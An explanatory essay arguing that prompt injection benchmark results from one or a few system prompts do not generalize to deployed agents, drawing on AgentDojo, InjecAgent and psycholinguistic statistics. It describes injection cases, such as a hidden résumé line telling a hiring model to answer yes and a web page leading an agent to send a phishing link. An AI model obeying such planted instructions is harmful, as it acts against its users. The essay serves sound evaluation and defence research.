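# Whether prompt injection robustness measured on a few prompt templates generalizes to deployed systems

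## What does a prompt injection test measure, and what does it hold fixed?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. Someone outside the system plants text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Researchers measure resistance by running many such attacks in a simulated setting and counting how many succeed. People then tend to cite the resulting percentage with the name of the model or defence but without a description of the test. How well that percentage predicts the results for a company running the same model with its own instructions, tools and customers depends on which parts of the test varied between runs and which stayed fixed.

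### What the model receives

A user's words are only part of the text that reaches the model. The developer of an application usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. *An Overview of System Messages*, a guide from the model developer Cohere, describes these prompts as a way to set the goals and behaviour for an interaction, and adds that the defaults differ from model to model. The developer may also include a few worked examples of the task, known as few-shot examples. Their number, choice, order and layout make up the few-shot format. Task framing covers the rest of how the task is presented to the model: the role the developer assigns to it, the user's request, the tools and the surrounding situation. In a test, the template is the fixed text around the parts that change.

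An agent is a language model with tools, which are functions it can call, for instance to read an inbox or make a bank transfer. It often calls several in a row, reading each result before choosing the next step. The system prompt, few-shot format, task framing and tools together make up a deployment context, the full configuration in which a model runs.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct prompt injections, in which a user's own input overrides the system prompt, from indirect ones, in which the text arrives in third-party data that the model retrieves, such as an email or a web page. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the indirect kind. A hiring manager uses an application to check whether each applicant has enough experience with a certain programming tool. One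 applicant adds a line to the résumé, in white text on a white page, telling the model to answer yes. The manager cannot see the line, but it remains when the PDF is converted to text, and the model may follow it.

The same paper expresses this as a formula. Let *s* be the application's instruction and *x* the data it processes. The application joins the two and sends them to the model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ means "followed by". An attacker who controls the data replaces *x* with a doctored version *x̃*, and the output becomes *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*). The attacker cannot alter *s* and, in the setting Liu and colleagues study, does not know it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to this joining of trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input.

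The response depends on both *s* and *x̃*, so a test that tries a thousand versions of *x̃* against a single *s* doesn't measure how the response changes with *s*.

### One test, step by step

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built AgentDojo, one of the most widely used tests of indirect injection against agents. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the workplace chat service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each environment has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and attacker tasks, which are things an outsider would like the agent to do.

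In one pair from the Slack environment, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague called Dora, whose email address is on her website, and the attacker wants the agent to send a phishing link to another colleague, Alice. Before the run starts, the software inserts the attacker's message at a placeholder in data the agent will have to read, in this case the text of a web page.

The model then receives the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools in that environment (Slack has 11) and the user's request. It calls the tool that fetches the page, which returns the page's content with the attacker's message inside it. The model must now choose its next call. It might only invite Dora, only send Alice the link, do both, or get stuck and do neither.

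Two short pieces of ordinary code compare the simulated environment before and after the agent's run. One checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, and the other checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same environment. The original version has 629 pairs: 40 × 6 in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the main attack succeeded in 47.7% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.9 percentage points. That interval comes from a standard formula for proportions and doesn't account for how the rate might change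 under a different system prompt.

Other tests define success a little differently, which affects how their figures compare. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the University of Illinois, excludes runs with malformed or nonsensical output from its headline rate. Liu and colleagues score how well the model performed the attacker's task, so a model that obeys the injection but does the task badly lowers the figure. Most frameworks count a single attempt per attack. When CAISI repeated five attacker tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

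### What changes between runs, and what does not

The table sets AgentDojo beside InjecAgent and Open-Prompt-Injection, the public platform that came out of the work by Liu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Changes between runs | Stays the same | Distinct system or instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues | 629 task pairs | Environment, user task, attacker task; attack wording in side experiments | System prompt, tool descriptions within an environment, layout of tool results, agent software | One per model |
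| InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues | 1,054 task pairs (17 × 62) | User task, attacker task, the tools on offer; one fixed attack phrase, present or absent | User's name, date, worked example, safety rules, response format | One in the main results for prompted agents, a second in an appendix |
| Open-Prompt-Injection, Liu and colleagues | 49 task combinations, 100 sampled text pairs each | User's task, attacker's task, data, five kinds of attack wording | Instruction for each task, message layout | Seven, one per task |

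AgentDojo's default system prompt is a few lines long. It names a fictional employee and her company, tells the model to use its tools instead of guessing, and doesn't mention security or untrusted content. All ten models in the original paper received it. Two Claude Sonnet models also got an extra passage on tool use, as Anthropic recommends, and Llama 3 got a longer one because it had no built-in way to call tools. Each model therefore ran through all 629 cases under one system prompt, except in tests of defences that change the prompt, such as one that adds a sentence telling GPT-4o to disregard instructions between certain marks.

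InjecAgent's main prompt is very different from AgentDojo's. It runs to several pages and includes a named user, a fixed time on a Tuesday morning in February 2022, one worked example about sending an email, and safety rules requiring the agent to refrain from risky actions and ask the user first. The test also starts later in the task. The software writes the agent's first tool call into the prompt as though the agent had already made it, then measures how the model reacts to the poisoned result, whereas an AgentDojo agent has to find the poisoned data itself. Low rates on the two benchmarks are therefore findings about quite different situations, even for the same model.

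In their appendix, Zhan and colleagues reran the tests with a short prompt that kept the user and the date but dropped the worked example and the safety rules. For attacks that harm the user in a single step, such as an unauthorized payment, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 14.7% to 11.0%. Among open models, it rose from 30.6% to 87.6% against Nous-Llama2-13b and fell from 91.9% to 42.9% against Llama2-70B. Two prompts are far too few to determine what caused these changes or how widely the rates would range across twenty prompts.

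Open-Prompt-Injection has no tools. Its seven tasks are standard language exercises such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarization, and each can serve as the user's task or the attacker's. For GPT-4, the instruction goes into the system message and the data into the user's message. Each task has only one instruction prompt, so if attacks succeed more often against spam detection than against summarization, the cause could be the task or the wording of its prompt, and the design cannot separate the two. In a side experiment on GPT-4, Liu and colleagues varied the number of few-shot examples and found that it made little difference to their strongest attack. They did not report a similar experiment on the wording of the instructions.

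Researchers have paid much closer attention to the attacker's wording than to the agent's prompt. In AgentDojo's own comparison on GPT-4o, three attack phrasings succeeded in under 6% of cases and a fourth in about half. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks against one particular model, which raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The InjecAgent paper lists its single fixed attack phrase and its short, simple scenarios as limitations, but not the agent's fixed prompt. Security testers naturally vary the attack and treat the system as given. That makes sense when they are testing one finished product, but the agent in a benchmark stands in for many products.

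AgentDojo has grown since 2024, mostly along the same lines. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task pairs. According to the Department of Commerce, a US government fork of the code fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks, added attacker tasks and a command-line environment, and connected the benchmark to a different testing framework. The department's description does not mention a wider choice of system prompts.

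A test normally also holds fixed the software that runs the agent and its tool calls, which may affect the results. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the UK government's version, uses different software from the original. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 31.4% of the time in this version, compared with 47.7% in the original, while the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed (8.5% compared with 7.3%). The tasks also appear to differ between the versions, so the gap can't be attributed to the software alone. Still, most readers would assume that both GPT-4o figures measure the same thing.

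### What varies between deployed systems

Companies, by contrast, build a variety of systems. A sample customer-service agent in 21st.dev's *System Prompts*, a vendor's guide for developers, has a system prompt that tells the model to be friendly, concise and solution-oriented, to follow the company's returns policy, and to offer a human agent when it cannot resolve a problem. Any of these instructions might affect how the model responds to an attack. An instruction to be solution-oriented could make the model readier to act on a request buried in a customer's message, while the option of offering a human agent gives it an alternative to obeying or ignoring an odd request. A benchmark whose prompt has neither instruction cannot measure the size of these effects. The guide also describes the system prompt as optional, so some agents may run without one.

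A single product can also use more than one prompt. Salesforce's *system instruction overrides* documentation describes a sample assistant whose instructions change mid-conversation as the user moves between general, professional, technical and creative modes.

Snowflake, a data-storage company, offers developers a coding agent with a built-in system prompt that covers file editing, code search and shell access, which lets the agent run commands on a computer. The developer can add to this prompt or replace it; the documentation's example turns the agent into a code reviewer. Two firms could therefore run the same model in the same agent software with entirely different system prompts. The untrusted text comes from source files and documentation instead of customers' messages, and a successful attacker gains the ability to run commands instead of, say, a refund. These are vendors' samples,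 so they don't show how often real customers change the defaults, but they do show how easily a developer can change what the benchmarks keep constant.

### The inference in question

A prompt injection benchmark estimates the attack success rate in a handful of deployment contexts, usually with the same system prompt in all of them. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent to customers needs the rate for a context that the benchmark almost certainly did not include. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) object to a similar generalization. Benchmarks typically insert the attack at one place in the agent's input and report the resulting rate as a property of the model, but moving identical text from a tool's output to its description reversed the order of 35 of 78 pairs of models.

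A low attack success rate *p* in a test suggests a low rate in deployment if *p* changes little when the context *c* changes, or if the test contexts fairly represent those in deployment. Running more attacks in the same contexts provides no evidence for either condition.

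## Why can more test cases not make up for too few templates?

Psychologists who study language had the same problem with words instead of prompts. Coleman described it in 1964, and Clark made it widely known in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the psychologists' thought experiment for readers who work with language models.

Suppose that people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter believes they spell nouns better. She picks some nouns and some verbs at random, tests her participants on both lists, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter, who believes the opposite, picks his own lists, recruits his own participants, and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

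Both did the arithmetic correctly, but her nouns happened to be a little easier than her verbs, and his happened to be a little harder. Each could repeat the experiment with a thousand new participants and would probably get the same result, with greater significance, because the words would be the same. The extra participants would only make it more certain that these particular nouns and verbs differ in difficulty, when the question was about nouns and verbs in general. Clark said that "almost everyone" in language research at the time had made this error, a remark reprinted in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*.

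In a prompt injection test, the templates correspond to the words and the attack attempts to the participants. Two laboratories could test the same two defences with thousands of attacks each and still reach opposite conclusions about which is better if each used its own three templates.

Ball and colleagues found differences of this kind in a much simpler task. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list, using 500 random lists for each wording of the question. With lists of 15 items, it was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when it came after. The usual margins of error are about 4 and 3 percentage points. Testing only one wording would have given a precise estimate of GPT-4's ability to count that was far off for the other wording.

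### Fixed and random effects

A factor in an experiment is fixed when the conclusions concern only the versions tested, and random when those versions stand for a larger population. A bank that tests its own finished assistant, with the one system prompt it will use, can treat that prompt as fixed, so testing more attacks will give it a better estimate of the assistant's attack success rate. A model developer who publishes an attack success rate for thousands of customers to rely on is making a claim about prompts nobody has tested, so for that claim the prompt is a random factor.

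The fixed-effect fallacy is making the developer's claim with the bank's analysis. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the example of a psychologist who compares two treatments for depression, with several therapists delivering each one, but ignores the therapists in the analysis. The result may then reflect who the therapists were, and recruiting more patients for the same therapists wouldn't help.

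Researchers have begun to apply Clark's argument to language models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-analyzes the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic and cites Clark's argument as a reason to model the test items as a random factor.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The evaluator wants to estimate *μ*, the average attack success rate over the whole target population of templates. Each template has its own true rate, *p* = *μ* + *a*, where *a* is positive for templates that are easier to attack than average and negative for those that are harder. The variance of *a* across templates is *τ*². A single trial scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it differs from the template's true rate by a chance error with variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of this variance over templates is *σ*².

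The evaluator draws *k* templates at random and runs *n* trials in each. The observed average is then

*μ* + (the mean of *k* template effects) + (the mean of *kn* trial errors).

The mean of *k* independent quantities has a variance *k* times smaller than that of a single one, so the template effects contribute *τ*²/*k* and the trial errors contribute *σ*²/(*kn*). Variances of independent quantities add, which gives

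standard error = √( *τ*²/*k* + *σ*²/(*kn*) ).

The number of trials per template, *n*, appears only in *σ*²/(*kn*). Raising *n* shrinks that term toward zero but does not change *τ*²/*k*, so the standard error cannot fall below *τ*/√*k* however many attacks the evaluator runs per template.

With one template, that floor is *τ*, the full spread between templates. The data also can't be used to estimate *τ*, because estimating a spread takes at least two templates. Most prompt injection studies, including AgentDojo, are in this situation.

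Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula one level down, for an evaluator who asks a model each test question several times. Repeating questions reduces the noise in the answers but not the variation from which questions were drawn. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Repetition can then remove at most two thirds of the variance, no matter how many times each question is asked.

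An evaluator can also run too few trials per template. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against taking a single output as representative of a prompt, because ordinary randomness in the output then looks like an effect of the prompt. A few trials per template are therefore worth running if the evaluator wants to separate *τ*² from *σ*², but thousands rarely are.

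### Three templates and 3,000 attacks

Suppose an evaluator tests a defence with 1,000 attacks in each of three templates, and the attack success rates are 1%, 2% and 6%. Overall, 90 of the 3,000 attacks succeed, or 3%. The table gives several 95% ranges that an analyst could compute from these results, with negative lower limits set to zero.

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
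| Pool all 3,000 attacks | 0.31 | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| Clustered formula from Miller, normal multiplier | 1.25 | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| Templates as the sample, average rate | 1.53 | 0% to 9.6% |
| Templates as the sample, one new template | 3.06 | 0% to 16.1% |
| Log-odds scale, typical template | – | 0.2% to 19% |
| Log-odds scale, one new template | – | 0.02% to 71% |

The pooled analysis computes its margin of error with the ordinary formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 3,000), which treats the 3,000 attacks as independent draws from one population. Ball and colleagues point out that this margin is only a lower bound when there are other sources of variation, as there plainly are here. If all three templates had a true rate of 3%, each observed rate would have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so a result of 6% would be more than five standard deviations away.

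To treat the templates as the sample, the analyst sets aside the 3,000 attacks and uses only three numbers, 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3, and their squared differences from it (4, 1 and 9) add up to 14. Dividing by two, which is one less than the number of templates, gives a variance of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.65 points. Dividing that by √3 gives a standard error of 1.53 points.

The multiplier also changes, because 1.96 is meant for a known standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is estimated from three observations and could easily be far too low. Student's *t* distribution allows for this, and with two degrees of freedom it gives a multiplier of 4.30. The margin is therefore 6.6 points and the upper limit is 9.6%.

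That range is for the average over all templates. A company about to deploy the defence has one template, probably a new one, so it needs a prediction interval, which adds the spread of individual templates to the uncertainty about the average. Here that gives 2.65 × √(1 + 1/3) = 3.06, and multiplying by 4.30 gives 13.1 points. The upper limit is about 16%, more than five times the published 3%.

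More attacks would barely change these figures. Trial noise accounts for about 0.3 of the observed variance of 7, which leaves 6.7 for *τ*². Running ten times as many attacks in the same three templates would reduce the standard error from 1.53 to 1.50. Spreading the original 3,000 attacks over 30 templates that vary as much as these three would reduce the standard error to about 0.57.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish. The design effect is 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example, the groups are templates with 1,000 attacks each, so even a *ρ* of only 2.3% gives a design effect of about 24. The 3,000 attacks therefore carry as much information about the average rate as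 126 attacks would if each had its own template. Even a million more attacks in the same three templates could not raise that number above 131.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for the reading test DROP and 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. But the method needs many groups. With three, it gives a standard error of 1.25, which is too small, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 makes the confidence interval narrower still. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, a statistical test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

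### Why these intervals are crude for small rates

The calculation that led to 9.6% also gives a lower limit of −3.6%, which is impossible for a success rate. The normal and *t* formulas assume that values scatter symmetrically around the mean, but attack success rates near zero probably don't. When the average is 3%, a template can be at most 3 points better than average but as much as 97 points worse, so a few bad templates may account for much of the risk. A sample of three will often miss them, and when it does, both the mean and the standard deviation come out too low, which makes the reported range too narrow. If no attacks succeed on any of the three templates, the standard error is exactly zero.

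A common fix is to calculate the limits on log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and then convert them back to percentages. This keeps every limit between 0% and 100% and allows for a long upper tail. For the three templates, it gives an upper limit of 19% for a typical template and 71% for a new one. These figures shouldn't be taken too literally either. Changing the scale moves the upper limit for a new template from 16% to 71%, so that limit mostly reflects the assumptions, which three observations are too few to check.

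*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes a related objection to using confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for small or clustered tests. It proposes a Bayesian model in which each task has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, with another parameter for how tightly the tasks cluster. An analyst could substitute templates for tasks, but with only three templates, the result would still depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about how much success rates vary between templates.

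### How often does ignoring the materials mislead?

Clark's remedy was a test that accounts for participants and words together. The field's usual tests use a statistic called *F*, which compares the difference between conditions with the background variation. Researchers computed *F*₁ with participants as the sample, averaging over words, or *F*₂ with words as the sample, averaging over participants. Clark's statistic, min *F*′, combines them as *F*₁*F*₂/(*F*₁ + *F*₂) and is always smaller than either.

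Many researchers later took the shortcut of claiming a general result whenever *F*₁ and *F*₂ were both significant, which isn't strict enough. If both equal 5, each is significant at the 5% level with 30 or so participants and words, but min *F*′ is 2.5, which is too small to be significant no matter how many participants and words there are.

*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) used simulations to estimate how often each test finds an effect when none exists. In extreme cases, *F*₁ and *F*₂ produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which means at least half the time if the intended rate was 5%. Requiring both tests to be significant did not keep the error rate at its intended level. But when words differed little in difficulty, or when participants responded to the treatment in much the same way, min *F*′ was too conservative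 and would miss real effects. The paper suggested testing for those kinds of variation first and choosing the analysis accordingly.

Social psychologists have likewise generalized from a few photographs. In a typical study, they show participants pictures of a few Black and a few white people and draw conclusions about responses to race, although the faces also differ in many other ways. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that analyses are substantially biased if they ignore the sampling of either participants or pictures. They found, as Wickens and Keppel (1983) had, that the false positive rate often exceeds 50% under realistic conditions.

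The three-template example gives similar numbers. Suppose two defences are equally good, and an evaluator tests each on its own three templates, with 1,000 attacks per template and the same variability as before. The true standard error is 4.9 times the one in the pooled analysis, so a pooled test at the 5% level would wrongly show a significant difference about 69% of the time, by a normal approximation.

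Too few stimuli can also hide real effects. In their 2017 review, Judd and colleagues showed that when the number of stimuli stays fixed, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a true effect only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%. In one research area they mention, the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli. AgentDojo is much more lopsided, with 629 task pairs and one system prompt.

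### When two defences share the same templates

Clark's critics accepted the statistics but thought researchers were applying the correction too widely. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to Deal with "the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, argued that the ordinary *F*₁ is often the correct test, especially when the experimenter has matched or counterbalanced the materials. Matching means choosing words for the two conditions that are similar in, for instance, length and frequency. In a counterbalanced design, every word appears in both conditions, with different participants, so a difficult word lowers the scores in both and has little effect on the difference between them. The two experimenters could not have counterbalanced their nouns and verbs, since a noun can't also serve as a verb, but they could have matched them.

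This reply doesn't help someone who quotes a single attack success rate. A rate of 3% for one defence has no second condition to subtract, so all of the variation between templates remains in it. The reply does help with comparisons. If an evaluator runs defences A and B in the same *k* templates, a template that is easy to attack raises both rates, and most of that effect cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference is

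√( *τ*ᵈ²/*k* + (*σ*ᴬ² + *σ*ᴮ²)/(*kn*) ),

where *τ*ᵈ² is the variance, from template to template, of the gap between the defences. The templates may differ enormously in how vulnerable they are. Only differences in the gap count.

The next table shows defence A from the earlier example and two possible sets of results for defence B, again with 1,000 attacks per template.

| Template | Defence A | Defence B, steady gap | Defence B, shifting gap |
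|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | 3% | 5% | 5% |

A pooled analysis cannot distinguish the two sets. In both, attackers succeed 90 times against A and 150 times against B, a difference of 2 points with a standard error of about 0.5 points, which puts it about four standard errors from zero. That calculation is reasonable for the set with the steady gap, because A is ahead by 2 points in every template and trial noise is the only visible source of error. The evaluator can say that A did better by roughly 1 to 3 points without knowing the attack success rate against either defence precisely.

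With the shifting gap, A leads by 1 point on the first template and 7 on the second, then trails by 2 on the third. The average gap is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% range from −9.4 to 13.4. These results give no good reason to prefer A on a new template.

*A Further Look at "the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (2003) examines counterbalanced experiments in which only some of the items show the effect. Similarly, a prompt injection defence may work well in some templates and badly in others, which seems quite likely if the defence consists of extra wording in the prompt. Analysts should therefore let both the baseline and the size of the defence's effect vary between templates. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argue more generally, in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, that results generalize best when the statistical model includes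 every kind of random variation the design allows for. A model that gave each template its own baseline but assumed the defence had the same effect in all of them would greatly understate the uncertainty when the effect varies.

Testing both models on the same attacks, as well as the same templates, may reduce the trial noise further. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, comparing two models question by question halves the variance of the difference between their scores if those scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. This reduces only the noise within templates, so it has the same limit as running more attacks.

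Three templates can also show the same gap between two defences by luck, or because the templates are alike. Judd and colleagues note that researchers who study faces often edit out facial hair and other peculiarities to make their pictures more uniform. This makes effects easier to detect, but the results then apply only to faces edited in the same way. Similarly, an evaluator who chooses three short templates for polite office assistants will probably see a more consistent gap between the defences, but the result will apply only to polite office assistants with short prompts.

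## Which psychology findings failed when the materials changed?

By the late 1980s, psychologists had contradictory evidence on whether jurors believe children. In some experiments, mock jurors found young children less credible than adults. In others they saw no difference, and in a third group they rated children aged six to eight as more credible.

### Fourteen witnesses of each age

*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) traced the contradiction to the witnesses on the videotapes. In the standard experiment, participants watched a video of either a child or an adult giving the same scripted testimony, then rated how credible the witness was. Because the words were the same, experimenters attributed any difference in the ratings to age. But they had usually filmed only one child and one adult, who could also differ in confidence, tone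 of voice, fluency and apparent sincerity.

Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses. Seven participants rated each witness, 294 participants in all. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had roughly an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier studies had each compared one child with one adult, so the result depended on which two the researchers filmed.

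Some of the spread within each age group must come from the raters, since an average of seven ratings is imprecise. This imprecision explains the earlier contradictions less well, because the raters in those studies all judged the same one or two witnesses for each age group.

Wells and Windschitl describe such an experiment as having a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. This applies Clark's argument about words to people on videotape. They add that the experiment can't show that age caused the difference even in its own data, because with one witness per age, everything peculiar to that witness changes along with the age.

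Using only one example per category can also produce a significant result in the wrong direction, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. Suppose adults are more credible on average, but the ranges for 14 children and 14 adults overlap by half. The child is more credible in 21 of the 196 possible child-adult pairs, so a researcher who picks one pair at random has a 10.7% chance of getting one of those. If the ranges overlap by 71%, the chance is 23%. Recruiting more participants then makes the wrong result more likely to reach significance.

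Using two witnesses of each age is not much safer. Even if age makes no difference, there is a one in three chance that both children will rank above both adults or both below them, and with enough participants that ordering will look like a reliable effect of age.

Wells and Windschitl also tested whether psychologists notice this kind of flaw. They emailed a description of a fictional study to 340 faculty members, graduate students and undergraduates at three universities and asked them to list any flaws; 226 replied. In the study, a researcher toured the United States with one male and one female accomplice, who asked 1,020 strangers for directions. The man got directions from 88% of the people he asked and the woman from 57%, and the researcher concluded that the gender of the person asking affects whether people help. Some versions of the description called the accomplices "the male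 accomplice" and "the female accomplice", and others named them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore.

With the general labels, only 8% of the faculty objected that the study needed other men and women, and none of the undergraduates did. With the names, 63% of the faculty, 46% of the graduate students and 8% of the undergraduates objected. Those who said how many more people the study needed almost always asked for one or two.

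The email experiment used only one fictional study, so another example might have given quite different percentages. The comparison between the two versions is sounder because both groups read about the same study. A similar change of label works for security results. "The model resisted 97% of attacks" sounds like a property of the model. Adding "while working for one fictional employee under one short system prompt" leads readers to ask about other employers and other prompts.

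### A few dilemmas that produced the result

The child-witness studies used too few materials. Greene and colleagues (2001) used dozens of moral dilemmas, but their result came from only a handful of them.

Greene and colleagues wanted to explain why most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save the same five. They proposed a dual-process theory, in which automatic emotional reactions drive the disapproval, while slower, controlled reasoning drives "utilitarian" judgments that killing one person to save several is acceptable.

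Brain scans are too noisy for a comparison of only two dilemmas, so the researchers wrote two sets. They classed a dilemma as personal if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than deflect an existing threat, and as impersonal otherwise. In the personal set, participants took longer to approve of the harmful action than to reject it, as the theory predicted if approval meant overriding an emotional reaction.

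McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, analyzed the response times for each dilemma separately. Several of the personal dilemmas gave no good reason for the harm, so almost everyone quickly rejected it, which lowered the average time for all rejections. When they dropped the dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved of the action, the difference in response time between approving and rejecting disappeared. Personal dilemmas simply took longer than impersonal ones. They concluded that neither the personal/impersonal distinction nor the dual-process theory had enough support.

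In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted the reanalysis and conceded that the response-time effect was an artifact, but he did not give up the theory. Partly because a colleague, Liane Young, had already shown him the same problem, he and his collaborators had run a new experiment, published in 2008, using only dilemmas with a genuine conflict. Participants answered some of them under cognitive load, with a second task occupying part of their attention. The load slowed utilitarian judgments but not the others, and the effect also appeared in an analysis that treated the dilemmas as the sample. Greene also cited evidence that patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as healthy people.

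His reply works as a defence of the theory, since the newer evidence doesn't depend on the faulty dilemmas, but it doesn't support the original response-time result. Similarly, a prompt injection defence may be good even if the published test of it provides little evidence that it is.

In 2011, other psychologists defended the theory with better-matched materials, 24 scenarios that Moore, Clark and Kane had written in 2008. Each scenario had a personal and an impersonal ending of almost the same length, and each participant saw only one of them. When the analysis treated the scenarios as the sample, people approved less often of direct physical killing than of killing by indirect means, so that part of the distinction held up. But they answered the personal versions faster, whereas in the corrected 2001 data the personal dilemmas had taken longer. The 2011 paper attributes the reversal to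 the older personal dilemmas being longer and more complicated than the impersonal ones.

The defence then used the slowest responses as evidence. If approving of personal harm involves an inner conflict, some of those approvals should take unusually long even if the average barely changes. The reanalysis found these slow approvals. In a new experiment with students at Princeton and in Hong Kong, the effect was significant in the American group and only a trend in the Chinese one. That experiment changed the people and the language, but both groups read the same 24 scenarios. The analysis also compared 24 data sets that each left out one scenario. These data sets overlapped almost completely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be.

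A few faulty test contexts can distort the average result of a prompt injection test, as faulty dilemmas did in the 2001 study. If the agent in some contexts lacks a tool that the attacker's goal requires, every attack there fails, whatever the model or defence, and the average attack success rate falls. Readers can't find those contexts if the evaluator publishes only the average. McGuire and colleagues could find the faulty dilemmas because they had the response times for each one.

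### Fifteen teams, five hypotheses

Both cases came to light after somebody noticed a problem, so they don't show how often changing the materials changes a result. *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) measured this directly. The suspicion behind the project was old. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, a review of two periods of self-criticism in social psychology, quotes Epstein's warning from the first period that even a repeatable result would probably not generalize across "minor variations in stimulus conditions".

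Landy and colleagues collected five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious prejudice, each supported by one unpublished study. Fifteen research teams wrote 64 sets of materials to test them, 12 or 13 for each hypothesis. The coordinators gave the teams neutral questions, such as whether negotiators who make extreme first offers are "trusted more, less, or the same", so that nobody would design a study to confirm a known answer. They assigned participants to the materials at random, so differences between kinds of people could not explain differences between the results. About 7,500 people completed the main studies, and the coordinators repeated all of them with a second sample of similar size.

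For four of the five hypotheses, at least two teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. In the second sample, this happened for three of the five. Landy and colleagues measured most effects in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. The narrowest range of effects for any hypothesis ran from −0.37 to +0.26.

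The table lists the main studies. The last column is a 95% prediction interval for one new set of materials, calculated from the published figures.

| Hypothesis | Average effect | Standard deviation between designs | Prediction interval for a new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report having automatic prejudices | *d* = 0.07 | 0.53 | −1.1 to 1.3 |
| Extreme first offers reduce trust | *d* = 1.04 | 0.78 | −0.7 to 2.8 |
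| People morally praise those who work without needing the money | *d* = 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.3 to 1.0 |
| In judging doping, a league's rules matter more than the law | *d* = 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| People who judge by moral rules are happier | *r* = 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.2 to 0.3 |

Landy and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported the hypotheses about extreme offers and needless work, but not the other three. Even for those two, the prediction interval includes zero, so another competent team could design a reasonable study and find no effect or the opposite effect. The intervals assume that effects scatter symmetrically around the average, and 12 or 13 designs are too few to establish that. Still, chance accounted for only 1% to 24% of the variation between designs, depending on the hypothesis.

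Results were much more consistent when the *same* materials were run again. The 64 effects in the first sample had a correlation of 0.92 with the 64 in the second, although the effects tended to be smaller in the second. With the two samples combined, Landy and colleagues reproduced all five original effects using the original materials, including the three that failed across the other teams' designs. A successful repetition was therefore little evidence that a hypothesis would hold up with new materials. Rerunning a benchmark with its usual system prompt is a repetition of this kind.

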